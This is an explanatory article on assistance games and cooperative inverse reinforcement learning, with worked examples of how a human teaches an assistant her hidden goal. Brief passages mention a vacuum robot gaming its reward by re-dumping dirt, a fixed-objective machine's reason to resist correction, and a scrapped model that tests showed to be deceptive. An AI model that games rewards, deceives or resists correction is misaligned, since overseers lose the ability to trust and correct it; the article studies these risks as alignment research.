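# Assistance Games and Other Cooperative Game Models of AI Agents and Their Human Principals

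## Agents, principals and games with a shared payoff

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system and the person it works for. Both are players and receive the same payoff, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. The person is called the human, H, or the principal, an economist's word for someone on whose behalf another acts. The AI system is called the assistant, A, or, in many papers, the robot, R. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its first widely used form. Researchers have since written variants in which the human can switch the assistant off, several humans want different things, or the assistant is a language model.

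Throughout this literature, researchers write down a game, solve it, and take the assistant's half of the solution as the right way for it to behave. If the assistant asks a question in the solution, it should ask that question in practice. "Cooperative" here means that the players' payoffs are shared or closely linked. Textbook cooperative game theory is a separate subject that studies how coalitions form and divide their winnings.

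### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the worry behind these models before the models existed. He described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants, so that it might win by those rules and still lose the nation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concluded that when machines act too fast for anyone to interfere, their owners must be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He saw the problem as a failure of communication, in which two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose but one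 has not fully conveyed that purpose to the other.

The usual illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt and the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

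Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the inventors of assistance games, uses the term "standard model" for the approach in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. This approach suits chess, but Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that it fails in social media, where algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to make their users' clicks more predictable. He supports this claim by citing a magazine article he co-wrote, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. The general argument doesn't depend on this example. Outside a laboratory, nobody can expect to write down everything they care about, and a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it.

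His alternative, set out in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell restated the case in an interview with The Information in October 2026, the week after OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. The resulting article, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, reports that tests had shown the model to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he regrets having introduced the language of alignment in 2014, because people take it to mean machines that match us perfectly and know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable.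 He also objected to treating alignment as a single procedure after which a system can run unattended. He criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development, and asked instead for compulsory state certification before a model reaches the market, as with passenger aircraft.

This is mostly consistent with the second principle, which doesn't require the machine to finish learning. An assistant can do well in an assistance game while still unsure what the human wants. But somebody still has to specify which preferences the assistant considers possible and how behaviour reveals them, and they could get this wrong, as Midas did with his wish.

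### Players who agree and still fail

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff for every combination of actions. Suppose a human and an assistant have an hour to get dinner ready and cannot communicate. Each can either shop or cook, and dinner requires one to shop and the other to cook.

| | Assistant shops | Assistant cooks |
|---|---|---|
| **Human shops** | 0 | 10 |
| **Human cooks** | 10 | 0 |

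Most games need two numbers in every cell, one per player. A shared-payoff game needs one.

A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. In a game with a single move, it is an action or a set of probabilities for choosing between actions. In a longer game, it specifies what to do after every history of observations. A best response is a policy that gives the highest expected payoff against the other player's policy. If the human shops, for example, the assistant's best response is to cook. A pair of policies is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, and it is optimal when no other pair has a higher expected payoff.

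The difficulty is that the table has two optimal pairs. The human may follow one and the assistant the other, so that both go shopping and there is no meal. If each tosses a coin to choose an action, they average 5. Even this is an equilibrium, because either action earns 5 against a coin-tosser, so neither player gains by changing alone.

Now suppose the human cooks badly, so that the payoff in the lower left cell is 6. The only optimal pair is then for the human to shop and the assistant to cook. The reverse is still an equilibrium, because if either player switches alone, the payoff falls to 0. In a shared-payoff game every optimal pair is an equilibrium, since neither player can improve on the highest shared payoff, but players can also settle into an equilibrium that is far from optimal.

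Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' optimal policy pair is the best the human and assistant can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns the reward. They acknowledge that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game, because a real assistant has made no prior agreement with the person it works with.

### Beliefs, and decisions with a hidden state

So far both players have known the payoff. Now suppose the assistant always cooks, and only the human knows whether she wants fish or pasta. The right dish gives a payoff of 10 and the wrong one gives 0. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that she wants fish, which is its prior. With no other information, it cooks fish and expects a payoff of 6.

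A machine whose definite objective was the average of the two possible ones would do the same. Russell concedes that uncertainty makes no difference to a decision if nothing can resolve it. It does matter once evidence can arrive. Suppose the assistant sees which wine the human has bought, and that she usually buys white on 90 per cent of the days she wants fish and 20 per cent of the days she wants pasta. The probability that she wants fish and buys white is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the probability that she wants pasta and buys white is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Seeing white therefore raises the assistant's probability for fish to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87, while seeing red lowers it to 0.06/0.38, or about 0.16. Cooking fish after white and pasta after red is right 86 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 8.6. The machine with the averaged objective still cooks fish whichever wine she buys,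 for an average payoff of 6.

The assistant's problem is a very small partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of one decision-maker who acts over time without seeing everything that matters. A POMDP has a state, which changes randomly with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the action taken; a reward for each state and action; and observations that carry some information about the state. The decision-maker uses its observations to form a belief, a probability for each possible state, which contains everything from the past that is useful for choosing well. A solution therefore assigns an action to every belief. It sometimes picks an action that brings no immediate reward, such as asking a question, because a more precise belief brings more reward later. Russell observes that AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the state of the world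 in the 1980s but mostly kept assuming a known objective. Including the human's wish in the hidden part of the state removes that assumption and requires no new mathematics.

The figures of nine in ten and two in ten matter as much as the prior. They make up the assistant's human model, or its assumptions about how a person with a given wish behaves.

### Three older models

Economists have studied delegation for decades as the principal–agent problem. In AI, an "agent" is anything that perceives and acts, whether or not it acts for someone else. In economics, the agent acts for a principal, as an employee does for an employer or a manager for shareholders, but has desires of his own. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) divides the resulting problems into three kinds. The principal may be unable to see whether the agent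 is working in her interest (hidden action, or moral hazard). She may be unable to judge his abilities before she hires him (hidden information, or adverse selection). Or both may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court. Her main tool is the contract. For example, an employer who can't watch a salesman pays him commission, which gives him a financial reason to work in her interest.

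The assistant in these games does not want money. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that misalignment in AI arises entirely from the gap in information, because if people could characterise the right reward function, they could program it in. LaCroix agrees that an AI system has no inherent values, but argues that a badly specified objective still creates a conflict of interest. Even with a perfect objective, LaCroix adds, a system too opaque to monitor can go wrong unnoticed.

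Another reason for caution is that an assistance game describes what an assistant would do if the human's payoff really were its own. Giving the assistant that payoff is a separate problem, because developers train current systems rather than writing their objectives in line by line. OpenAI, for example, presumably did not set out to build the deceptive model that it scrapped. If training failed to give an assistant the human's payoff, the assistant would look much more like the employee in an economist's principal-agent model.

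In Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the members of an organisation still have different information, but they share one payoff, so their interests don't conflict. For example, two branch managers might each know their local price and have to order stock before they can share what they know. Marschak and Radner study which decision rule each manager should follow and how much it would be worth paying to let them talk. Radner also studied sets of rules that no member can improve by changing only his own. Such rules form an equilibrium but, as the dinner with the bad cook shows, they need not be the best the team could have.

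An assistance game is a team problem in which the only private information is the human's knowledge of the payoff. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses the team vocabulary, defining the solution of an assistance game as a "team strategy". Team models also assume that someone can give every member a rule in advance, which fits assistance games poorly. A firm can train its branch managers to follow such a rule, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both human and assistant with a joint policy is infeasible in reality.

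The closest related model is the hidden-goal Markov decision process, which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues presented in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). They had in mind software that sorts email and machines that help people with disabilities do daily chores. In their model, an assistant sees a person's actions but not their goal, and chooses actions to help. They call the person, not the assistant, the agent. The model is a POMDP, and Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete (as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time), even when the outcome of every action is certain. The person follows a fixed policy, which the assistant treats as part of its environment.

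### The human as a player

A fixed policy doesn't account for people behaving differently when someone is trying to help them. In the wine example, if buying the color she fancies less lowers the payoff by 1 point, the human could still choose to buy white whenever she wants fish and red whenever she wants pasta. She would then go against her taste in wine on 14 evenings in a hundred, which lowers the average payoff by 0.14, but dinner would always be right. The expected payoff would rise from 8.6 to 9.86, so her old habits were not her best response to being helped. She wouldn't have to tell the assistant about the change, because it already cooks fish with white and pasta with red.

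A hidden-goal process that treats her habits as fixed cannot include this improvement, because she does not choose her policy in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as the crucial difference from Fern's model. Once the human is a player, the shared payoff gives her a reason to teach, so the designer does not have to add teaching as a separate goal. Her actions also carry different information. A bottle of red leaves a 16 per cent chance that she wants fish if she shops by habit, and no chance if she is signalling. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* treats it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the assistant's belief after an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else.

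The coordination problem arises again in the same way, because red could instead mean fish and white could mean pasta. That code is also an equilibrium, worth 9.14 because it goes against her preference more often. Once a pair was using it, neither player would have a reason to abandon it alone.

Wiener doubted that people in real contests work out best replies to best replies. He pointed out that Nelson won at sea by judging from the enemy fleets' record that they were inexperienced, whereas a commander who assumed the best possible enemy would have fought a long and indecisive war. The same caution applies to assuming that a partner plays perfectly. Suppose the assistant can phone the human, and each call deducts 1 point from the pair's score. If it assumes she shops by habit, it calls her whichever wine she buys, because a 13 or 16 per cent chance of ruining a dinner worth 10 points loses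 more on average than the call does, and the pair earn 9. If it assumes the wine is a code, it is certain it has understood her and never calls. If she in fact bought the red because it was on offer, the pair's average falls back to 8.6.

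## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the office-supplies game

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and looks for the reward function it maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that maximises it. Guessing what someone wants for dinner from the wine she usually buys is a simple example of IRL. IRL seems to offer an easy way to give an assistant the right objective: let it watch a person, work out her reward function, and then maximise that function itself.

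Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this plan. One is that a robot that learns people want coffee in the morning, and adopts their reward function, will want coffee too. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, told the AI existential risk podcast AXRP (2021) that such a robot would wash its own face and then try to drink the coffee. A useful robot would have the coffee ready while the person was still washing her face. This flaw is easy to fix. The assistant's objective should always be to maximise the human's reward, and it should get better at this as it learns what the reward is.

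The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, so she makes her coffee as efficiently as she can. That is a poor lesson, because it doesn't show where she keeps the spare beans or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. The robot also can't ask what the steam button does. Hadfield-Menell pointed out in the interview that under IRL a person can't use language to describe what she wants, and can only show the system how she would like it to talk.

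Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, therefore makes the human a player who knows that the assistant is learning from her.

### The definition

Hadfield-Menell described CIRL to AXRP as the simplest base case of an assistance game. It has eight elements. A cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates each one. A human and an assistant prepare a meal together. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes) but can't tell the assistant which.

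| Element | What it is | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| World states, S | What both players can see of the world | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| Human's actions | What she can do at each step | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or nothing |
| Assistant's actions | What it can do, which may differ | The same |
| Transitions, T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New units join those already prepared |
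| Reward parameters, Θ | The possible values of θ | Sandwich, soup |
| Reward, R | A number for each state, pair of actions and θ | 1 for the dish she wants, otherwise 0 |
| Prior, P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ | Nothing ready, and each dish has probability 1/2 |
| Discount, γ | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | How much less a late dinner counts |

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward, and the next state is drawn according to the transition probabilities. θ stays fixed throughout the game, which is a strong assumption about a person.

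The assistant's policy can use the whole history of states and actions, and the human's policy can also use θ. The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ) over all steps t, where aₜᴴ and aₜᴬ are the human's and the assistant's actions.

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) diagram who knows what in several proposals for safe AI. They point out that the assistant in CIRL never sees its rewards and may still be unsure of their total when the game ends, so it's slightly misleading to say that it "receives" a reward. If it did see its rewards, it could often work out θ from them and would have little need to watch the human.

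Everitt and colleagues compare this with reward modelling, in which a system learns a model of the reward from human feedback and receives whatever reward the model outputs. Distorted feedback therefore changes the system's reward. In CIRL the reward comes directly from θ, so an assistant that misled itself about the human's wishes would serve her badly and receive less reward. This is true by definition, but an engineer would still have to find a way to build such an assistant.

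### Why the human teaches

The table includes no separate reward for teaching or learning. As in the wine example, the human teaches because the reward is shared, so she may choose a worse action now if it gives the assistant more information about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the assistant also has a reason to learn, because it gets more of the shared reward when it knows what she wants. It should therefore watch her actions and sometimes try things that will make her wishes clearer.

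In the cooking game, a human who ignored the assistant's need to learn might start with meat, but both dishes contain meat, so the assistant couldn't learn which one she wanted. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation, reports simulations in which the human chose at random among ingredients that were useful for her dish and the assistant used IRL. With three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the pair failed to make the right dish up to half the time. The optimal pair always made it. With two recipes, for example, the human in the optimal pair began with tomatoes if she wanted soup and did nothing if she wanted a sandwich. Doing nothing wasted a turn, but the assistant could infer that she wanted a sandwich because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup.

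In earlier research on optimal teaching, the teacher's goal is for the pupil to learn efficiently, whereas in CIRL teaching is valuable only for the reward it brings. A human who plays optimally stops teaching when another lesson would reduce the total reward, even if the assistant is still unsure about θ.

### Replacing two players with one

Finding an optimal pair of policies can be extremely hard when two players know different things. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied the general problem, a decentralised POMDP, in which several players share a reward but each has its own observations. They proved that it is NEXP-complete even with two players and a limited number of steps. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential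 time, in which the exponent grows exponentially. Exact methods for an ordinary POMDP take only exponential time. The decentralised problem is harder because each player has to consider what the other may have seen and what the other believes about them.

In a CIRL game, θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore use a method from control theory that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed for teams in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). The method uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only the information that all the players share and, at each step, gives every player a rule for turning their private information into an action.

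Nayyar and colleagues show how much this reduces the search in a one-move problem. Two players each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose one of two actions. Each player has 16 possible strategies, so a full search compares 256 pairs. The coordinator can find the best pair of rules for each value of the shared bit separately, so it checks only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs.

In the cooking game, the coordinator sees the ingredients and everyone's past actions. The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator tells it what to do. The human knows θ, so he gives her a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". He can turn any pair of policies into instructions of this kind, and the players can follow any instructions he gives, so his best plan earns the same reward as the best pair of policies. Because he is a single decision-maker who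 doesn't know θ, his problem is a POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states.

When the human prepares tomatoes under this rule, the coordinator knows that she wants soup. The assistant sees the same action and, if it knows the rule, reaches the same belief. Since the solution of a POMDP depends only on the current belief, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant needs only the current world state and its belief about θ. The human needs both of these and θ itself. She can work out the assistant's belief because she has seen everything it has.

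This is a big improvement on the general problem, but the coordinator has very many options because he must choose an action for the human under every possible θ. If the human and the assistant each have four actions and there are two recipes, he has 4² × 4 = 64 options at every step. With six recipes he has 16,384. Malik and colleagues removed the factor that grows with the number of recipes by noticing that, for any plan the assistant might follow, an algorithm can directly calculate the human's best action for each θ. The algorithm then only has to search over the assistant's actions. In tests that Hadfield-Menell reports, with two ingredients and three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six in about 0.3 seconds.

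Malik and colleagues' method also works for a human who makes mistakes. The original solution gives the assistant the right policy only if the human always picks her best action. Their method can model her as Boltzmann-rational, meaning she chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the reward she can expect after that action, and β sets how reliably she picks the best one. Because Q accounts for how the assistant will respond, she still teaches it, but less reliably.

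CIRL games can still be hard to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated game. In each round, the human sees a θ, which can change between rounds, and acts once, and then the assistant responds once. Even with ten values of θ and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ policy pairs, or about 30 billion. The researchers' efficient algorithms learn to earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. This limit concerns the worst cases, and many games will be easier. But it holds even if a single planner chooses both policies, so it does not come from the players failing to coordinate.

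A designer can avoid some of this work by fixing the human's policy in advance, as Fern and colleagues did, and looking only for the assistant's best response. *AssistanceZero* (2025) calls the resulting problem an "assistance POMDP". Because the human's policy is fixed, the human can no longer choose to teach the assistant.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theory with a game small enough to solve by hand. It's an example of apprenticeship learning, in which a human first demonstrates a task and an assistant then works alone. In this game, each phase is a single action. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant sees what she makes and then produces 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

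The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the human values paperclips compared with staples. If the human and the assistant make p paperclips and q staples in total, their reward is θp + (1 − θ)q. The assistant starts with a uniform prior over θ.

When the assistant moves, no more evidence will arrive, so it can only choose the output with the highest expected reward. If the average of θ under its belief is m, making p paperclips and q staples has an expected reward of mp + (1 − m)q, which depends on the belief only through m. An assistant that is sure θ is 0.3 should therefore do the same thing as one that thinks θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6.

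The 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), the 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each is worth 50 whatever m is. The assistant should therefore make 90 staples if m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each if m is in between.

Now suppose that the human behaves as IRL assumes an expert does, and maximises her immediate reward. Two staples earn her 2(1 − θ), two paperclips earn 2θ, and one of each earns 1. She makes staples if θ is below 0.5 and paperclips if it's above. She has a reason to make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips, and if it sees one of each, it takes θ to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

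The human can predict all of this, which means she is really choosing between three totals.

| She makes | The assistant makes | Total reward | Total if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is better for her than making staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446. It is better than making paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best response is therefore to make one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

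At θ = 0.49, an expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the human instead makes one of each item, she gets only 1, a loss of 0.02. But the assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so she gains 4.1 later.

The assistant's policy is still a best response after she makes this change. If she makes two staples, θ is now between 0 and 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still best. If she makes one of each, θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with an average of 0.5, and the assistant still makes 50 of each. An assistant that still expected an expert would wrongly conclude from one of each that θ was exactly 0.5, but in this game the mistake would do no harm.

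The example proves the theorem that in some apprenticeship games, expert demonstration is not the human's best response to an assistant that expects it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption on which IRL rests, and they warn that wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software bugs.

How much teaching helps depends on the game, and in this one it helps very little. Averaged over all values of θ, an expert and an assistant that learns from her earn 69. If she teaches, they earn about 69.27, almost as much as the 69.28 or so they would earn if the assistant knew θ from the start. If the assistant ignored her demonstration and always made 50 of each, they would earn only 51.5. So nearly all the benefit comes from the assistant watching her, even if she makes no effort to teach. Teaching helps only people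 who value the two products about equally.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

The gap was much larger in the paper's experiment, which simulated both the human and the robot. The human steered the robot around a grid for the first half of each run, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward on each square depended on how near it was to either 3 or 10 points on the map, and θ gave the weight of each point. The robot knew where the points were but not their weights. It estimated the weights with a standard form of IRL, then maximised reward under that estimate.

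Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared an expert's demonstration with a teacher's. The expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that square was. The teacher chose her route by a rule that approximates a best response. The rule scores each route by its total reward, minus a penalty if the places she visits differ from those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her θ. In the paper's illustration, this sent her to both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate of the rewards across the map was much closer to the truth.

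They tested both methods on the same 500 randomly chosen values of θ. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by working from an estimate of θ. Hadfield-Menell reports the averages.

| Regret | 3 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Teaching | 0.2 | 4.3 |

With 10 points, regret fell by almost three quarters, although the distance between the robot's estimate of the rewards and the true ones fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot's overall estimate was still poor, but it had presumably learned the parts that mattered for deciding where to go.

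A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected its teacher to be. Teaching worked best when the robot expected behaviour between random and perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what the teacher does. If it expects perfect behaviour, she can't show it which value of θ is hers when many values lead to the same perfect route.

This was a favourable test for teaching because the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which a person would have to guess. The experiment is evidence of how much a well-informed teacher could gain, but the prediction that experienced users will behave like this still has to be tested with human participants.

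### Agreeing before play

The coordinator in the proof gives the human and the assistant their rules before the human sees θ, but a real pair has no such prior agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the calculation may still help in training people to be better teachers, and leave open how two independent players could arrive at policies that suit each other. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell put "solution" in air quotes. He said that an assistance game really provides a way to work out how well a given human strategy and a given assistant strategy do together, and that the designer can't choose the human's strategy.

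An example from the dissertation shows how badly two sensible players can do without an agreement. A human is equally likely to love lava or to hate it just as much, and her tastes are otherwise the same in both cases. She demonstrates one of two equally good routes on a map without lava. The assistant must then choose between a region with lava and one without. If she picks her route at random, the assistant learns nothing about lava and might as well pick at random too. Neither can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell shows that they could do better, with no loss in the quality of her route, if one route meant that she loved lava and the other that she hated it. But either route could carry either meaning, and if she uses one code while the assistant uses the other, the assistant will choose the wrong region every time.

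## How assistant and human come to read each other's actions

The human who loves or hates lava needs an assistant that interprets her routes using the same code she does. If they have never agreed on a code, each can still reason about how the other reasons.

A literal assistant makes the simplest assumption, that the human acts as if she were alone. IRL produces this kind of assistant. A pragmatic assistant assumes that she chooses her actions partly so that it will understand her. The term "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose particular words.

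Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference between literal and pragmatic robots with a robot that wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement, which is always allowed. A literal robot assumes that she is acting as she would alone, and that she would be equally likely to take the grass or the pavement if both were allowed. If it starts at even odds, it raises its probability that the grass is forbidden to 2/3. A pragmatic robot assumes that she is trying to teach it and would have walked on the grass if she could, so it concludes that the grass is certainly forbidden. Both conclusions follow from the robots' assumptions, but if she was only going for a walk, her choice doesn't justify the pragmatic robot's certainty.

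### Teaching and reading in the kitchen

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a human takes the same actions with a literal assistant and a pragmatic one. She wants soup, but each assistant starts out believing that she wants salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn she waits. The literal assistant doesn't work out that she wants soup. The pragmatic one reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make that clear, so it finishes the soup.

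This kind of reasoning could go on forever. The human's best action depends on what the assistant will infer from it, which depends on how the assistant thinks she chooses, which depends on what it thinks she expects it to infer. Fisac and colleagues end the regress with a model from research on human teaching. They assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational and that she values each action partly for the belief it will produce in the assistant. The assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the same probabilities with which she chooses. In a solution, she chooses well, with some noise, given how the assistant interprets her actions, and it interprets them correctly given how she chooses.

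They computed how often the human and the assistant cooked the right dish when there were four recipes and the assistant started with no idea which one the human wanted.

| How reliably the human picks her best action | Human acts as if alone, literal assistant | Human teaches, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

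Both players' behavior changes between the two columns, so these figures can't show how much of the gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the assistant's reading of her actions. Malik and colleagues separated the two effects using their faster method for solving CIRL games.

The method changes the Bellman update, the step by which a planning algorithm works backwards from the end of a task. A plan for the assistant consists of an action now and, for each action the human might take, a further plan. The algorithm values the further plans first. If Q(s, aᴴ) is the expected value of what follows her action aᴴ, the value of the whole plan is

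V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π(aᴴ | Q) Q(s, aᴴ)

The state s includes θ, the sum runs over the human's possible actions, and π is the probability that she chooses each one. For a perfectly rational human, the sum equals the largest Q-value. The update is "generalized" because π can be any rule that depends on the Q-values, such as one that picks a random action a tenth of the time. Fisac and colleagues' method worked only for Boltzmann-rational humans and could not guarantee the best policy.

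Malik and colleagues trained some assistants to expect a teacher and others to expect someone acting as if alone, then paired each with both kinds of simulated human. With four recipes, and with humans who always chose their best action, the pairs made the right dish this often:

| | Pragmatic assistant | Literal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Human teaches** | 100% | 100% |
| **Human acts as if alone** | 74% | 70% |

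Nearly all the gain came from the human's teaching. How the assistant read the human's actions mattered more in one case, where a literal assistant that expected the human to make mistakes succeeded only 75 per cent of the time with a teacher. But humans who acted as if alone and made mistakes succeeded only 36 to 48 per cent of the time, whichever assistant they had.

So it matters whether real people teach. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with both kinds of assistant in a simulated kitchen. The assistants did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic one did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both, and one explained that she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. These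 results are encouraging, but each task lasted only two moves, and the experimenters had told participants which assistant was a "student" that expected teaching.

Two players who both reason this way may still settle on different codes, as with the wine and the lava. Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to converge on an obvious choice, such as a blue button for a blue object, which game theorists call a focal point. However, the equations do not distinguish this choice from the others.

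### One block from the wrong shape

Fisac and Elle Lazarski returned to this problem in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, which uses a game where the task itself makes one code stand out. A human and an assistant take turns building a shape from four blocks. The human wants either a tall shape or a wide one. Her first block doesn't show which, because both shapes need it, and the assistant puts the second block on top, which suits both. The tall shape now needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The human places the third block and the assistant places the fourth. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

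Suppose the assistant gives the wide shape a probability of b, and the human puts the third block at the side. Acting alone, she would certainly do this if she wanted the wide shape. If she wanted the tall one she would do it half the time, since the order doesn't matter. A literal assistant's new probability for the wide shape is therefore

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b is 1/4, this comes to 0.4, so the assistant still thinks the tall shape more likely and puts the last block on top. Putting the third block on top herself wouldn't help, because the assistant would then be certain that she wanted the tall shape. She therefore gets the tall shape either way. The same happens whenever b is less than 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then less than 1/2. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake. An assistant that allowed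 for mistakes would learn even less from the side block.

Lazarski and Fisac call this assistant incorrigible, since the human cannot correct it in time. One reason is that the game gives her so few options. They leave out moves such as putting a block far from the others, because in their model such moves are exponentially less likely whichever shape she wants. They add that an assistant that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and not act. That might well be a better outcome for a human who wanted the wide shape.

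Their pragmatic assistant avoids the trap by imagining a chain of simpler players:

- H0 is a human who acts as if alone.
- R1 is a literal assistant, which expects H0.
- H2 is a human who expects R1 and chooses the block that will get the best response from it.
- R3 is the pragmatic assistant, which expects H2.

H2 assumes that R1 is Boltzmann-rational and so sometimes makes mistakes. With b = 1/4 and β = 1 for R1, R1 only slightly favours the tall shape after a side block, so it adds a second side block 40 per cent of the time. After a top block, R1 is sure of the tall shape and wrongly adds another top block only 12 per cent of the time. H2 can therefore expect the following points from the last two blocks.

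| H2's block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She does better with a side block if she wants the wide shape and a top block if she wants the tall one. R3 can work this out too, so it completes the wide shape when it sees a side block.

The two players never had to agree on this code, because both could derive it from the same model of a person acting alone. Relying on that model also means the method can't help the human with the lava. Her two routes are equally good however she feels about lava, so R1 would learn nothing from either route, H2 would have no reason to prefer one, and R3 could infer nothing from her choice.

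Lazarski and Fisac prove that a fully rational R3 and H2 are an optimal pair in any game that meets two conditions. First, the actions H2 might choose for one goal must not overlap with those she might choose for another, so that each action identifies a single goal. Second, after any of these actions, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. No pair can earn more than that, so a pair that earns it is optimal. One round of reasoning from H0 to R3 then solves the game, and the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

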